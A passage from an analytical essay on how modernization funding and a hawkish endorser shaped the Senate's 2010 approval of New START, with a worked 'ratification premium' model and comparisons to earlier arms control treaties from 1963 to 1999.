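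Snowe talked mostly about verification. As a member of the Intelligence Committee, she valued two improvements on START I. New START would count actual warheads and require Russia to mark every missile and heavy bomber with a unique code, which START I had required only for missiles on mobile launchers. But she also said senators had to be certain their questions about modernization "have been satisfactorily resolved", and that the November plan had directly answered many of them.

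Lugar had supported the treaty throughout and presented the funding as one of its benefits. He said the political agreement on modernization would be harder to maintain without New START. Voinovich, quoted by Courthouse News, said that "overwhelming evidence" favored ratification.

At least five of the 13 linked their support to the money: Alexander, Cochran, Corker, Isakson and, less strongly, Snowe. Their statements show the reasons they were willing to defend in public, which may not be the reasons that decided their votes. For example, a conservative who wanted the inspections back could cite the $85 billion as proof that he was not weak on defense, and a senator who wanted a new factory at home would naturally talk about deterrence instead. The speeches are better evidence of what these senators thought their colleagues and voters needed to hear, and in that respect they suggest that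 the money mattered.

An opponent and a supporter of the treaty also thought the funding had been decisive. DeMint said the treaty "had no chance of ratification" until Obama agreed to spend billions on nuclear weapons. McKeon (2019), in *Recalling the Senate Review of New START*, wrote that Obama's personal assurance to the appropriators "achieved its purpose". Neither was neutral, since DeMint was complaining about "backroom trading" and McKeon had coordinated the ratification effort as an aide to Biden.

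### What the opponents said

Mark Kirk, Charles Grassley of Iowa and John Cornyn of Texas each explained his vote against the treaty at some length without complaining about the funding. Kirk feared that Obama would slow missile defenses against Iran to keep Russia in the treaty. He also calculated that 18 inspections a year would take more than 40 years to cover Russia's 800 permitted launchers. Grassley and Cornyn objected to Russia's advantage in tactical weapons. Grassley had voted for both START I and the Moscow Treaty, so he did not oppose arms control in general.

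A year earlier, Grassley and Cornyn had signed the letter that made modernization a condition for any further cuts to the nuclear arsenal. By December 2010 the administration had gone a long way toward meeting that condition, but both senators voted against the treaty for other reasons.

David Vitter of Louisiana listed modernization funding last among his four objections and called the progress on it "major but ultimately inadequate". The funding seems to have removed objections more often than it won votes.

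### Generals and former secretaries of state

Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* gives the simpler explanation that the 13 Republicans found the national security arguments for the treaty compelling. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the Senate on December 20 that a long delay might force the military to divert "scarce resources" to tracking Russian forces. Gates urged the Senate to approve the treaty on the morning Alexander announced his vote.

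The last six Republican secretaries of state also supported the treaty, and Alexander cited them near the beginning and end of his speech. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, credited former officials and retired commanders with giving "just enough anchor" to Republicans who were drifting away from arms control.

The former secretaries of state's influence is hard to separate from that of the money, because the money was one of their reasons for supporting the treaty. In a joint Washington Post article, which Alexander had printed in the Congressional Record, Kissinger, Powell, George Shultz, James Baker and Lawrence Eagleburger argued for ratification on the grounds that the treaty would restore verification, that it left the United States free to build missile defenses, and that Obama had agreed to modernize the weapons complex. They gave Kyl much of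 the credit for adding $14 billion to an original $70 billion.

Condoleezza Rice, the sixth, published her own article five days later under the headline "New Start: Ratify, with Caveats". Her first caveat concerned modernization. If Obama had offered nothing for the weapons complex, some of the six might have endorsed the treaty less warmly or stayed silent.

The lapse in inspections also gave senators a reason to act that month. Alexander expected the new inspections to produce a "treasure trove of intelligence". Grassley also regretted the lapse, but he blamed Obama for it, because START I had allowed the two countries to extend their inspections for five years. Snowe, who voted yes, similarly complained that the administration had failed to arrange a temporary agreement.

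These arguments can't explain why the party split, because all 39 Republicans could read Mullen's letter and the secretaries' articles, and Obama's $85 billion promise was the same for all of them. Something about the senators or their states must have made 13 of them more willing to agree.

### Ideology and retirement

Ideology explains part of the difference. All four Republicans from New England voted yes, and Snowe, Collins and Brown were among the party's most moderate senators. Murkowski had just won reelection as a write-in candidate after losing the Republican primary, so she owed her party little. Supporting the treaty probably carried little risk with the wider public, since 73 percent of Americans favored ratification in a CNN poll that November.

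Ideology does less to explain the votes of Alexander, Corker, Cochran, Isakson, Bennett and Johanns, who were conservatives from Republican-leaning states. Cochran, Isakson and Bennett voted yes, while the other Republican senators from their states, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, Saxby Chambliss of Georgia and Orrin Hatch of Utah, voted no.

Bennett may have voted for the treaty because he was leaving the Senate. He, Gregg and Voinovich were all departing in January and no longer had to face Republican primary voters. LeMieux was also leaving but voted no. Three of the four departing Republicans who voted therefore supported the treaty, compared with 10 of the 35 who were staying. That difference is large, but it rests on only four departing senators. The treaty would have passed even if all three had voted no.

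### Oak Ridge and the missile bases

The two Tennessee senators, Alexander and Corker, had an obvious local interest in the UPF, which was planned for Oak Ridge. Alexander said, "This is not home cooking by Jon Kyl," praising Kyl for pursuing modernization even though none of the facilities was in Arizona, Kyl's home state.

Local interest did not have the same effect elsewhere. Texas has the Pantex plant, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. South Carolina has the Savannah River Site, which handles tritium for the warheads, and Nevada has the former nuclear test site. The five Republican senators from those states all voted no. Tennessee stood to gain more than any of them, though, because it would get one of the two big new buildings. The other was going to New Mexico, whose two Democratic senators voted yes.

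Senators from the states with land-based missiles split mostly by party. The Air Force keeps these missiles at bases in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, with some of the Wyoming base's silos across the border in Nebraska and Colorado. Eight of the ten senators from these five states voted yes, including all seven Democrats and one Republican, Johanns of Nebraska. The other two Republicans, Barrasso and Enzi of Wyoming, voted no.

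The Wyoming senators' amendment, which Kerry kept them from bringing up, would have required Obama to certify that he would not consider further cuts to land-based missiles when he chose their replacement. Barrasso complained that the administration was asking senators to ratify the treaty before it had decided how many missiles to keep. Its plan was to keep "up to 420" of the 450 then in service. Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, supported the amendment and had drafted a change to it, but he voted for the treaty without the amendment.

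Enzi wanted a guarantee for the missile silos, but he also thought the Senate should be free to send the treaty back to Russia. The guarantee alone might not have changed his vote.

### Would the treaty have passed without the money?

The table shows what would have happened if the senators who linked their support to the funding had voted no without it. It also shows the result if the three absent Republicans had come and voted no. Kyl said that Bunning, one of the three, would have voted no. Bond, another of the three, had been showing colleagues classified material on the treaty's verification rules, and it had given Grassley serious doubts.

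| Senators voting yes | Yes votes | Margin with 97 voting (65 needed) | Margin with 100 voting (67 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 71 | 6 to spare | 4 to spare |
| Without Alexander, Cochran and Corker | 68 | 3 to spare | 1 to spare |
| Also without Isakson and Snowe | 66 | 1 to spare | 1 short |
| Also without two more Republicans | 64 | 1 short | 3 short |

The treaty could have lost all five votes and still passed the final vote, but with only one vote to spare, and opponents would have had a strong reason to bring in the absent senators. Murkowski, Voinovich and Bennett announced their support only after Alexander did. If two of them were waiting for a party leader to go first, the treaty could have failed without him. The timing doesn't prove that they followed him, since the cloture vote that day was going to force them to take a position anyway.

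The modernization funding was therefore probably necessary for the Senate to approve the treaty in December 2010, but it was not sufficient. The program as a whole is more likely to have been necessary than the last $5 billion or $6 billion, because Corker and Isakson had voted for the treaty in committee before the administration offered that money.

The bargaining over money may also have helped the treaty by keeping Kyl from lobbying against it. He said in his closing speech that he had not urged "a single colleague" to oppose New START until Democrats filed the motion to end debate. McKeon recalled that Kyl had persuaded Republicans to stay neutral for much of 2010, which forced the administration to negotiate with him. Their neutrality also meant that nobody of his standing spent the summer and fall collecting votes against the treaty.

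Kyl promised to behave differently if the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty ever came back to the Senate, and to urge every one of his colleagues to oppose it.

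## Why would a president pay a hawkish expert for an endorsement?

The Obama administration needed at least nine Republican votes, but for more than a year it bargained mainly with one Republican. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why that can make sense. Senators who know little about a treaty look to a colleague who knows more, so a president may do best by winning over that colleague. The three political scientists also argue that a president whom the Senate sees as a dove has to concede more for this support than a hawk would, and they call the difference the ratification premium.

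The theory builds on an old argument about Richard Nixon, a longtime anticommunist who visited China in 1972. Leaders know more about foreign countries than voters do, so when a dove proposes cooperation with a rival, voters can't tell whether conditions are right or the dove simply likes cooperation. A hawk dislikes cooperation, so a hawk who proposes it probably has good reasons. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) cites several studies in which cooperative policies won more support at home when hawks carried them out.

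As a dove, Obama had trouble winning senators' trust in 2010. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that people who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not be effective negotiators. Michael McFaul, who served on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on asking senators to trust him, but that they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

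### A president who wants cuts either way

The model has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty. The endorser is a senator who specializes in defense and knows as much about the adversary as the president does. The pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority, knows only the odds that the adversary can be trusted. They play in this order:

1. Chance decides whether the adversary will comply with a treaty or renege on it. Only the president and the endorser learn which.
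2. The president proposes an American cut in return for a fixed cut by the adversary, which accepts if the American cut is large enough.
3. The endorser supports the treaty or declines to.
4. The pivotal senator sees what the endorser did, and votes.
5. If the Senate approves the treaty, the United States makes its cut. The adversary makes its own only in the world where it complies.

Every player values the outcome by the same formula:

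U = (1 − m_D) + γ·m_D/(m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of American resources that goes to the military, and m_F is the same share for the adversary. The first term is what the United States has left for everything else. The fraction is the American portion of whatever the two countries are competing for, which grows with American military effort and shrinks with the adversary's. Hawkishness, γ, is how much a player values winning that competition compared with spending at home. If the treaty fails, the two senators may also receive a partisan gain, π, from defeating a president of the other party.

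Suppose military effort is 0.30 at home and 0.20 abroad, and a treaty would cut them to 0.25 and 0.15. (Real military budgets are much smaller, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) An adversary that reneges stays at 0.20.

A dovish president with γ = 1 starts with a utility of 1.30. The treaty raises it to 1.375 if the adversary complies. If the adversary reneges, it still rises, to about 1.306, because a president this dovish values the savings at home more than the lost influence abroad. Such a president would sign the treaty even knowing that the adversary would cheat, so the pivotal senator can't learn from the signature whether the cuts are safe.

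More hawkish presidents don't have this problem. With these starting figures, any president with γ above 1.25 would refuse to make even a small cut unless the adversary cut too, so senators could treat the president's signature as evidence that the treaty was safe, and nobody would need an endorser.

Without side payments, a dove facing a hawkish endorser can either propose a small cut that the endorser will support, which is certain to pass, or propose a deeper cut without an endorsement and risk losing. The pivotal senator has to reject an unendorsed treaty some of the time, because a dove who could count on approval would propose the same cut even when the adversary was going to cheat. As a result, the Senate rejects some safe treaties and approves some unsafe ones.

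### The endorser's minimum price

A side payment gives the president a way to get the deeper cut endorsed. If the endorser's support decides the outcome, the endorser compares the treaty plus the payment, t, with no treaty plus the partisan gain. Supporting the treaty is worthwhile if

U(treaty) + t ≥ U(no treaty) + π

so the lowest acceptable payment is

t = U(no treaty) − U(treaty) + π

Suppose the endorser has γ = 1.5 and π = 0.1. Without the treaty, the endorser's utility is 0.70 + 1.5 × 0.30/0.50 = 1.60. With the treaty, the utility is 0.75 + 1.5 × 0.25/0.40 if the adversary complies and 0.75 + 1.5 × 0.25/0.45 if the adversary reneges.

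| | Adversary complies | Adversary reneges |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without the treaty | 1.6000 | 1.6000 |
| Utility with the treaty | 1.6875 | 1.5833 |
| Partisan gain from rejection | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Minimum price | 0.0125 | 0.1167 |

The endorser charges more than nine times as much when the adversary will cheat. A treaty that the adversary honors is worth 0.075 to the dovish president, who therefore gains by paying 0.0125 for it.

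The endorser requires more compensation for deeper American cuts. If the treaty doubled the American cut to 0.10 and left the adversary's unchanged, the compensation required with a compliant adversary would rise from 0.0125 to about 0.043. A president who has to compensate the endorser will therefore propose a smaller cut. In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that the president's best choice is the cut preferred by someone whose hawkishness is halfway between the president's and the endorser's. In this example that cut is only about 0.017, so the president would propose 0.05 only if the adversary insisted on it.

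In this example, the endorser asks for a premium only for partisan reasons. If π were zero, the endorser would gain 0.0875 from a treaty that the adversary honored and would support it without a premium. Partisanship and hawkishness can also be hard to tell apart. For the deeper cut of 0.10, a senator with γ = 5 and no partisan motive would ask for the same premium, 0.043, as the partisan with γ = 1.5.

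Kreps and colleagues go further and claim that every partisan would behave identically to some more hawkish nonpartisan, but this is not true of every treaty. The smaller cut would raise the American share of the competition from 0.60 to 0.625 if the adversary complied, so a nonpartisan hawk would support it without payment, however large γ was. A senator who wanted payment for such a treaty would have to have a partisan motive.

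### Why colleagues can believe a purchased endorsement

In the model, other senators can learn from an endorsement even though the president paid for it, because they also see the payment. If the endorser accepts a payment of at least 0.0125 but less than 0.117, senators can infer that the adversary will comply, since the endorser would have demanded more otherwise. The pivotal senator can then safely vote for the treaty.

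Even a strongly partisan endorser can inform colleagues this way, because raising π increases both prices equally and leaves the gap between them at about 0.104. That gap depends on how much the endorser would lose if the adversary cheated, so a hawk's endorsement is especially informative.

A president can also pay too much. If the payment is 0.117 or more, the endorser supports the treaty whether or not the adversary is going to cheat, so the pivotal senator learns nothing from the endorsement and rejects the treaty.

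Paying the pivotal senator directly would usually cost more than paying the expert. The senator doesn't know whether the adversary will comply, so the president would have to offer more than any president would pay for an unsafe treaty. An expert who already knows whether the adversary will comply needs only enough to prefer the treaty. The pivotal senator may also do better by leaving the bargaining to a hawk, who will hold out for smaller cuts.

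Kreps and colleagues expect the payment to be military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict, though the equations don't specify its form. They reason that a senator who vouched for the country's safety in return for an unrelated favor would look bought. Extra military spending also offsets part of the cut that the hawk dislikes. Obama offered Kyl this kind of payment.

Such a payment may also leave the president's dovish reputation intact. In a Pew survey in December 2010, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, and they probably knew even less about the budget for the weapons complex. Voters who notice only the treaty will still see the president as a dove, even if overall military effort hardly falls. The next president from the same party then starts with the same credibility problem.

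### Polarization and executive agreements

Political polarization raises the premium in two ways. It widens the gap in hawkishness between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator, and it increases what the other party gains from a president's defeat. As a result, more presidents count as doves who need an endorser, the endorser demands more, and the treaties that can pass make smaller cuts.

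In the example, raising π from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the price from 0.0125 to 0.0625. At a π of about 0.16, the payment would cost the president as much as the treaty was worth.

A president in this position has a reason to use an executive agreement, an international agreement that doesn't need two-thirds approval from the Senate. The president may still have to bargain for votes if Congress must pass laws or provide money to carry out the agreement and the president lacks a friendly majority. But the pivotal legislator would be different, since a simple majority in the 2010 Senate would have required no Republican votes.

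### Russia's reaction

Kreps and colleagues simplify the negotiation by assuming that the adversary's concession is fixed in advance. A foreign government might instead refuse to make its own cuts once it saw how much the United States planned to spend elsewhere. The assumption works for the money Obama promised for nuclear weapons. They note that Russia doesn't seem to have objected to it, and New START expressly allowed both countries to modernize. But the assumption fails for missile defense, because Obama also offered senators assurances on that, and Russia had warned before the signing that it might withdraw over a build-up.

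It also leaves out a possibly cheaper option. A president could tell the other government that the Senate will reject the treaty without better terms, then use the resulting concession to win over the endorser. Kreps and colleagues answer that an endorser can't credibly promise to stop making demands once the two governments have signed. Kyl, for example, did most of his bargaining over the $80 billion and $85 billion plans after the signing in Prague.

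Another difficulty is that Russia had little to cut. In early 2011 it was already below the limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers. It exceeded only the limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. In the example, a smaller cut by the adversary brings the endorser's two prices closer together. With no cut, the prices would be the same, and the endorser's colleagues would learn nothing from an endorsement. To apply the model to New START, one has to read "reneging" more broadly, as Kreps and colleagues allow, to include any later Russian action that made the American cuts unsafe.

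Goldfien argues that foreign governments like to deal with elected hawks, who can win approval at home. But hawks can be harder to reach agreement with. According to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawk can more credibly threaten to walk away from talks after an election, and this advantage can lead hawks to turn down deals that would have helped both countries. A hawkish president might therefore avoid the ratification premium because the talks produced no treaty.

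### A promise in place of a payment

In the model, the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all. In 2010 the treaty could take effect within weeks of the Senate's vote, while the money depended on ten years of budget requests and votes in Congress. The resolution of ratification required only a report if Congress provided less than the plan called for.

An endorser who doubts a promise will ask for a bigger one. In the example, someone who sees an even chance of receiving the money would want a promise of 0.025 instead of 0.0125. Much of what Kyl asked for seems meant to improve those odds. He wanted funds that Congress had already appropriated, requests covering several years at once, and assurances from the people who wrote the spending bills. When Alexander announced his vote, he claimed only that Obama's letter and the appropriators' support made the plan "more likely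 to become a reality", according to the Congressional Record (2010).

Doubtful promises also make the endorsement harder to interpret. Suppose the president promises 0.15. Colleagues who take the promise at face value will see that it exceeds 0.117 and suspect that the adversary will cheat. But if the endorser expects to receive only half of what was promised, the promise is worth 0.075 to them, and they would accept it only if the adversary was going to comply. Colleagues therefore need to know both what the president offered and how much the endorser trusts the president.

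The money was also hard to withhold from an endorser who refused. In the model, an endorser who refuses normally loses the payment, which is the reason to agree to the deal. But the administration sent the larger plan to the Senate the day after Kyl declined to back a vote. If other Republicans approved the treaty, he would get the modernization program without supporting an agreement he disliked.

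### What the other senators could see

Republican senators knew the terms in detail from Kyl and Corker's memo. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Democrat who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, made the memo public by having it printed in the Congressional Record's *START Treaty Ratification* (2010).

Some of the bargaining stayed private until 2015, when the State Department released the summary of the November 12 meeting in Arizona. Officials noted in the summary that they needed a schedule "if we are to make a deal", according to the email that Verma forwarded. Kyl had publicly told the Senate on December 22 that the added money was not "a matter of some kind of negotiation", according to the Congressional Record.

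The value of the payment was harder to judge, since the increase could be calculated as anything from $4.1 billion to about $22 billion. To interpret an endorsement as the model assumes, Kyl's colleagues would also have needed to know how much funding he would require to support the treaty if Russia could be trusted, and how much if it couldn't. Senators probably couldn't have put a number on either, but they could probably make the rougher judgment that a lifelong skeptic would not support a dangerous treaty for a few new buildings.

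### Kyl as the endorser

Kyl fits the description of an endorser well. Republicans had in effect deputized him to negotiate for them, and Alexander said of Kyl's work on nuclear weapons, "when he talks, we listen". In Arizona, Kyl recommended that the administration also brief Sessions and John Thune, who both later voted no.

Kyl's refusal is harder to explain. The International Business Times reported that Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist at Brookings, thought at the time that Kyl might be "bargaining" for a firmer commitment. In the model, this would mean the offer was still below the minimum he would accept. The midterm elections may have raised that minimum by making a defeat for Obama more valuable to Republicans.

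But money may never have been enough to win Kyl's support. In November he praised the White House's "good-faith" efforts, while congressional aides said that he was still worried about missile defense (The Washington Times (2010)). A month later he argued that the treaty's language limited American defenses in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans stiffen opposition to nuclear treaty with Russia* (2010). He opened the Senate debate with ten objections, and *Time* wrote that some of them raised doubts about whether he had negotiated in good faith. In the model, a large enough payment can make up for any objection, but some of Kyl's objections concerned the treaty's text, which the administration could not change without renegotiating with Russia.

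Kreps and colleagues write that Kyl "withdrew his support" in November, but he had never publicly promised it. If other senators had treated him as the model's informed expert, his refusal of an $85 billion program should have alarmed them, but thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty.

### Corker as the substitute

Kreps and colleagues describe Corker as the endorser who replaced Kyl, and whom Obama won over without changing the package. They use a left-right scale based on senators' votes as a stand-in for hawkishness. It places Corker to the right of the pivotal senator but to the left of Kyl, so his endorsement should have required smaller concessions than Kyl's.

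Offering the same package to an endorser who would accept less can make the endorsement less informative. For example, a second senator with γ = 1.5 but no partisan motive would support the treaty for nothing if the adversary was going to comply, and for about 0.017 if it wasn't. An offer of 0.05 would win this senator's endorsement in either case, so colleagues would learn nothing from it, whereas they could learn something from the partisan's acceptance of the same offer.

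By this reasoning, Corker's colleagues could learn less from his support in December than from his committee vote in September, before the funding increase. Someone who had already supported the treaty with less funding was unlikely to be ignoring danger to get the extra money.

Some evidence suggests that Corker persuaded other senators to support the treaty. The Congressional Record lists Alexander, Scott Brown, Lisa Murkowski and Mike Johanns as cosponsors of the missile defense amendment that Corker wrote with McCain and Lieberman, and all four voted for the treaty. But they may already have made up their minds. Alexander also announced his vote before Corker did in the last days of the debate, so Alexander may have been the more important endorser.

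Richard Lugar is a bigger problem for the model, in which one well-informed senator who would oppose an unsafe treaty is enough to reassure the others. Lugar was the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee and had worked on Russian nuclear weapons for decades, and he supported New START without asking for anything in return. Perhaps Republicans thought he was so fond of arms control that he would have supported a bad treaty too. If not, they needed something other than information about Russia.

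The speeches of December 2010 point toward the second possibility. Corker said that Kyl had "informed this body" about the condition of American weapons and factories, and Alexander praised Kyl for drawing attention to them. Alexander had read the spending plan and visited the facilities himself, so he did not have to infer their condition from what Kyl would accept. He argued that having fewer warheads was safe only if the remaining ones worked.

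For a senator who thought this way, the $85 billion was part of what made the treaty safe, and it could win that senator's vote regardless of who else endorsed the treaty. Kreps and colleagues assume for simplicity that only the endorser benefits from the payment, but in 2010 every senator who wanted a stronger arsenal stood to benefit. They acknowledge that if other senators benefit, a president might be able to buy their votes even for an unsafe treaty.

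## Were other arms control treaties paid for in the same way?

Presidents made concessions to win votes for arms control treaties long before New START. In 1963 John F. Kennedy made written promises about nuclear weapons to win approval of a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1979 Jimmy Carter agreed to raise defense spending while seeking votes for SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. The table compares these bargains with four others.

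| Treaty and president | Recipients | What the president promised | Cost to the president's own aims | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963: Kennedy (Democrat) | Joint Chiefs of Staff, then Everett Dirksen | Underground tests, strong laboratories, readiness to resume banned tests | High: he had wanted to end all tests | 80–19 |
| SALT I, 1972: Nixon (Republican) | Defense secretary and Joint Chiefs | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber | Low: he wanted both | 88–2 |
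| SALT II, 1979: Carter (Democrat) | Joint Chiefs, then Sam Nunn | Defense spending growth of about 4 percent | High: he had requested 3 percent | None; Carter withdrew it |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996: Clinton (Democrat) | Joint Chiefs and weapons laboratories | Strong laboratories and a program to maintain warheads without tests | Probably low: the program already existed | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002: Bush (Republican) | Nobody | Almost nothing | None | 95–0 |
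| New START, 2010: Obama (Democrat) | Jon Kyl, then other Republicans | About $85 billion for warheads and the weapons complex | Moderate: he wanted some of it anyway | 71–26 |

### Kennedy's assurances in 1963

Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. In June 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that such a ban would endanger national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for adequate on-site inspections, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). In July, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on how to monitor underground tests, so they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

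Steven Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, gives a domestic reason for the retreat. Kennedy could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to support a complete ban, and he believed the Senate would reject one without their support. A breakthrough in Moscow would not have removed either obstacle.

The Chiefs worried that even the limited treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to let down its guard. They made their support conditional on four "safeguards", measures that the United States could take on its own without breaking the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* prints them in full. The Chiefs wanted the government to:

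- run an aggressive program of underground tests to improve American weapons
- maintain modern laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists
- stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The Senate's party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, then suggested that Kennedy confirm his policy in writing. *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963) gave them eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", which covered all four safeguards. Kennedy promised the "equipment, facilities, personnel and funds" for underground tests but named no sum. Some of the other assurances, such as a promise that the treaty would not change the status of East Germany, had little to do with testing.

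The Congressional Research Service credits the letter with winning over Dirksen, and through him the Senate. Dirksen read it to his colleagues on September 11. Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, cited the letter's promises about testing when he announced his support that day, according to the debate reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). But Hartke talked at least as much about protecting babies from radioactive fallout, so he might have voted for the treaty without the letter. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, with 76 percent of voting Republicans in favor.

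The underground tests proved more valuable to the military than could be foreseen in 1963. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, said in 1971 that without them the country would have had missiles only a fraction as effective as the Poseidon and the Minuteman III. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Kennedy's treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet atmospheric tests, but the concession he made to win its approval supported the kind of weapons development he had hoped a complete ban would stop.

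Most of the promises outlasted Kennedy, who was assassinated that November. The Office of the Historian's *December 1963* lists a "safeguards" program that the Pentagon drew up for its fiscal 1965 budget, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992. But readiness for atmospheric tests declined because it was expensive and seemed less and less useful. President Gerald Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred any spending on it in 1993.

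### Nixon's easy bargain

SALT I consisted of two agreements that Richard Nixon signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile defense sites. The five-year Interim Agreement limited the construction of launchers for long-range missiles.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs demanded new weapons in return for supporting the agreements. Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber, and to increase other defense spending. He gave up little, since his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, as Kreps and colleagues point out. Nixon had already requested extra money for Trident before the negotiations ended.

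The leading hawk in the Senate was Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state whose endorsement had also been important in 1963. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment calling for equal limits in the next treaty, which did him no harm in 1972 but made his successors' negotiations harder. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2.

Nixon may have made a larger concession in the negotiations themselves. He and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and Miller argues that this was partly because Laird and the Chiefs would have demanded too much in return for accepting one. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of a ban. If Miller is right, hawks got a weaker treaty as well as new weapons, much as they had in 1963, and comparing side payments alone would understate what they received.

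### Carter and Sam Nunn

Carter spoke in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. He then canceled the B-1, one of the two weapons Nixon had promised the Chiefs. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly" because critics took it as evidence that Carter was soft on defense.

SALT II faced a skeptical Senate even before Carter signed it in June 1979. In November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, estimated that the White House needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

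Carter won the Joint Chiefs' support fairly easily but still needed the backing of a senator whom others trusted on defense. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter with an earlier treaty on the Panama Canal but was now thinking of running for president. Two White House aides predicted he would demand a "huge and well-publicized price". In late June he came out against the treaty.

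The administration turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head", and that senators therefore looked for a colleague they could trust.

Nunn said in July that he would support the treaty in return for a substantial increase in defense spending. On August 2 he and two colleagues asked Carter for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. After five years, growth of 5 percent would produce a budget about 10 percent larger than growth of 3 percent. Nunn wanted more for the whole defense budget, whereas the increases Kyl won in 2010 went only to warheads and the weapons complex.

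Carter resisted for months. Kreps and colleagues report that he disliked the idea of spending more than even the Pentagon had requested. Giving Nunn the spending he wanted could also lose votes on the left. In March, senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by adding weapons that the treaty didn't cover.

Carter agreed to part of the increase in October and announced growth of about 4 percent on December 12. Nunn was still not satisfied. Five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about the "ongoing slippage" in American military strength compared with the Soviet Union's. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

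It is hard to know how close Carter came to winning the Senate's approval of SALT II. Nunn had voted against releasing a hostile committee report on the treaty in December, and people thought he was leaning toward approval, but he never promised his vote. The treaty's limits lasted, at least for a time, without the Senate's consent. Platt (1982) noted in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that Ronald Reagan's administration was observing SALT II while it built up American nuclear forces.

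### The test ban defeat of 1999

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It banned all nuclear explosions, as Kennedy had wanted, and skeptics asked how the United States would know that its warheads still worked. Congress had already set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to preserve the laboratories' skills and keep the weapons reliable. In 1995 Clinton also announced six safeguards, including modern laboratories, the ability to resume tests and better monitoring of other countries.

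The safeguards won over the military, as they had in 1963. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the Chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". The Senate also agreed to write the safeguards into its resolution as binding conditions. Joe Biden, who presented them, argued that this would hold later presidents to promises that Clinton could make only for himself.

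But Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, found that the safeguards did not satisfy Republicans. The directors of the weapons laboratories supported the treaty only hesitantly, which was especially damaging because they knew the warheads best and their laboratories stood to benefit from the safeguards.

Kyl began organizing opponents in the spring of 1999. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to release the treaty until Clinton submitted other agreements that Helms hoped to defeat. In late September Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered a vote with only ten hours of debate. Democrats had been demanding a vote for months and accepted.

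Bower blames the White House for doing little to prepare for the Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). On October 11, Clinton asked the Senate to postpone the vote, according to International Information Programs' *Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT*. Two days later the treaty lost by 48 votes to 51, with only 7 percent of Republicans in favor.

Opponents gave up little by voting no. The safeguards in the resolution never took effect, but the Stockpile Stewardship Program had a legal basis independent of the treaty. Kyl was in a similar position in 2010.

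Even Richard Lugar refused to support the test ban. Bower thinks the refusal of moderates like Lugar gave opponents crucial momentum. Lugar's refusal also showed Republicans that he would oppose an arms control treaty he thought was bad. His support for New START should therefore have reassured them, but most still voted against it.

Clinton had done much better two years earlier with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a Senate also controlled by Republicans approved by 74 votes to 26. Helms had demanded changes to the State Department and the United Nations, along with legislation on missile defense, before he would let the treaty out of his committee. These demands don't fit the claim by Kreps and colleagues that hawks will ask for military spending because unrelated favors look improper. But Helms's influence came from his control of the committee. His colleagues did not need his assurance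 that the treaty was safe, so he had less reason to care how his demands looked.

Concessions got the Chemical Weapons Convention to a vote, but Clinton also campaigned for it personally, chemical manufacturers lobbied undecided senators, and Lugar quietly won over colleagues. The test ban treaty had no comparable campaign and no industry support.

### Bush's free approval

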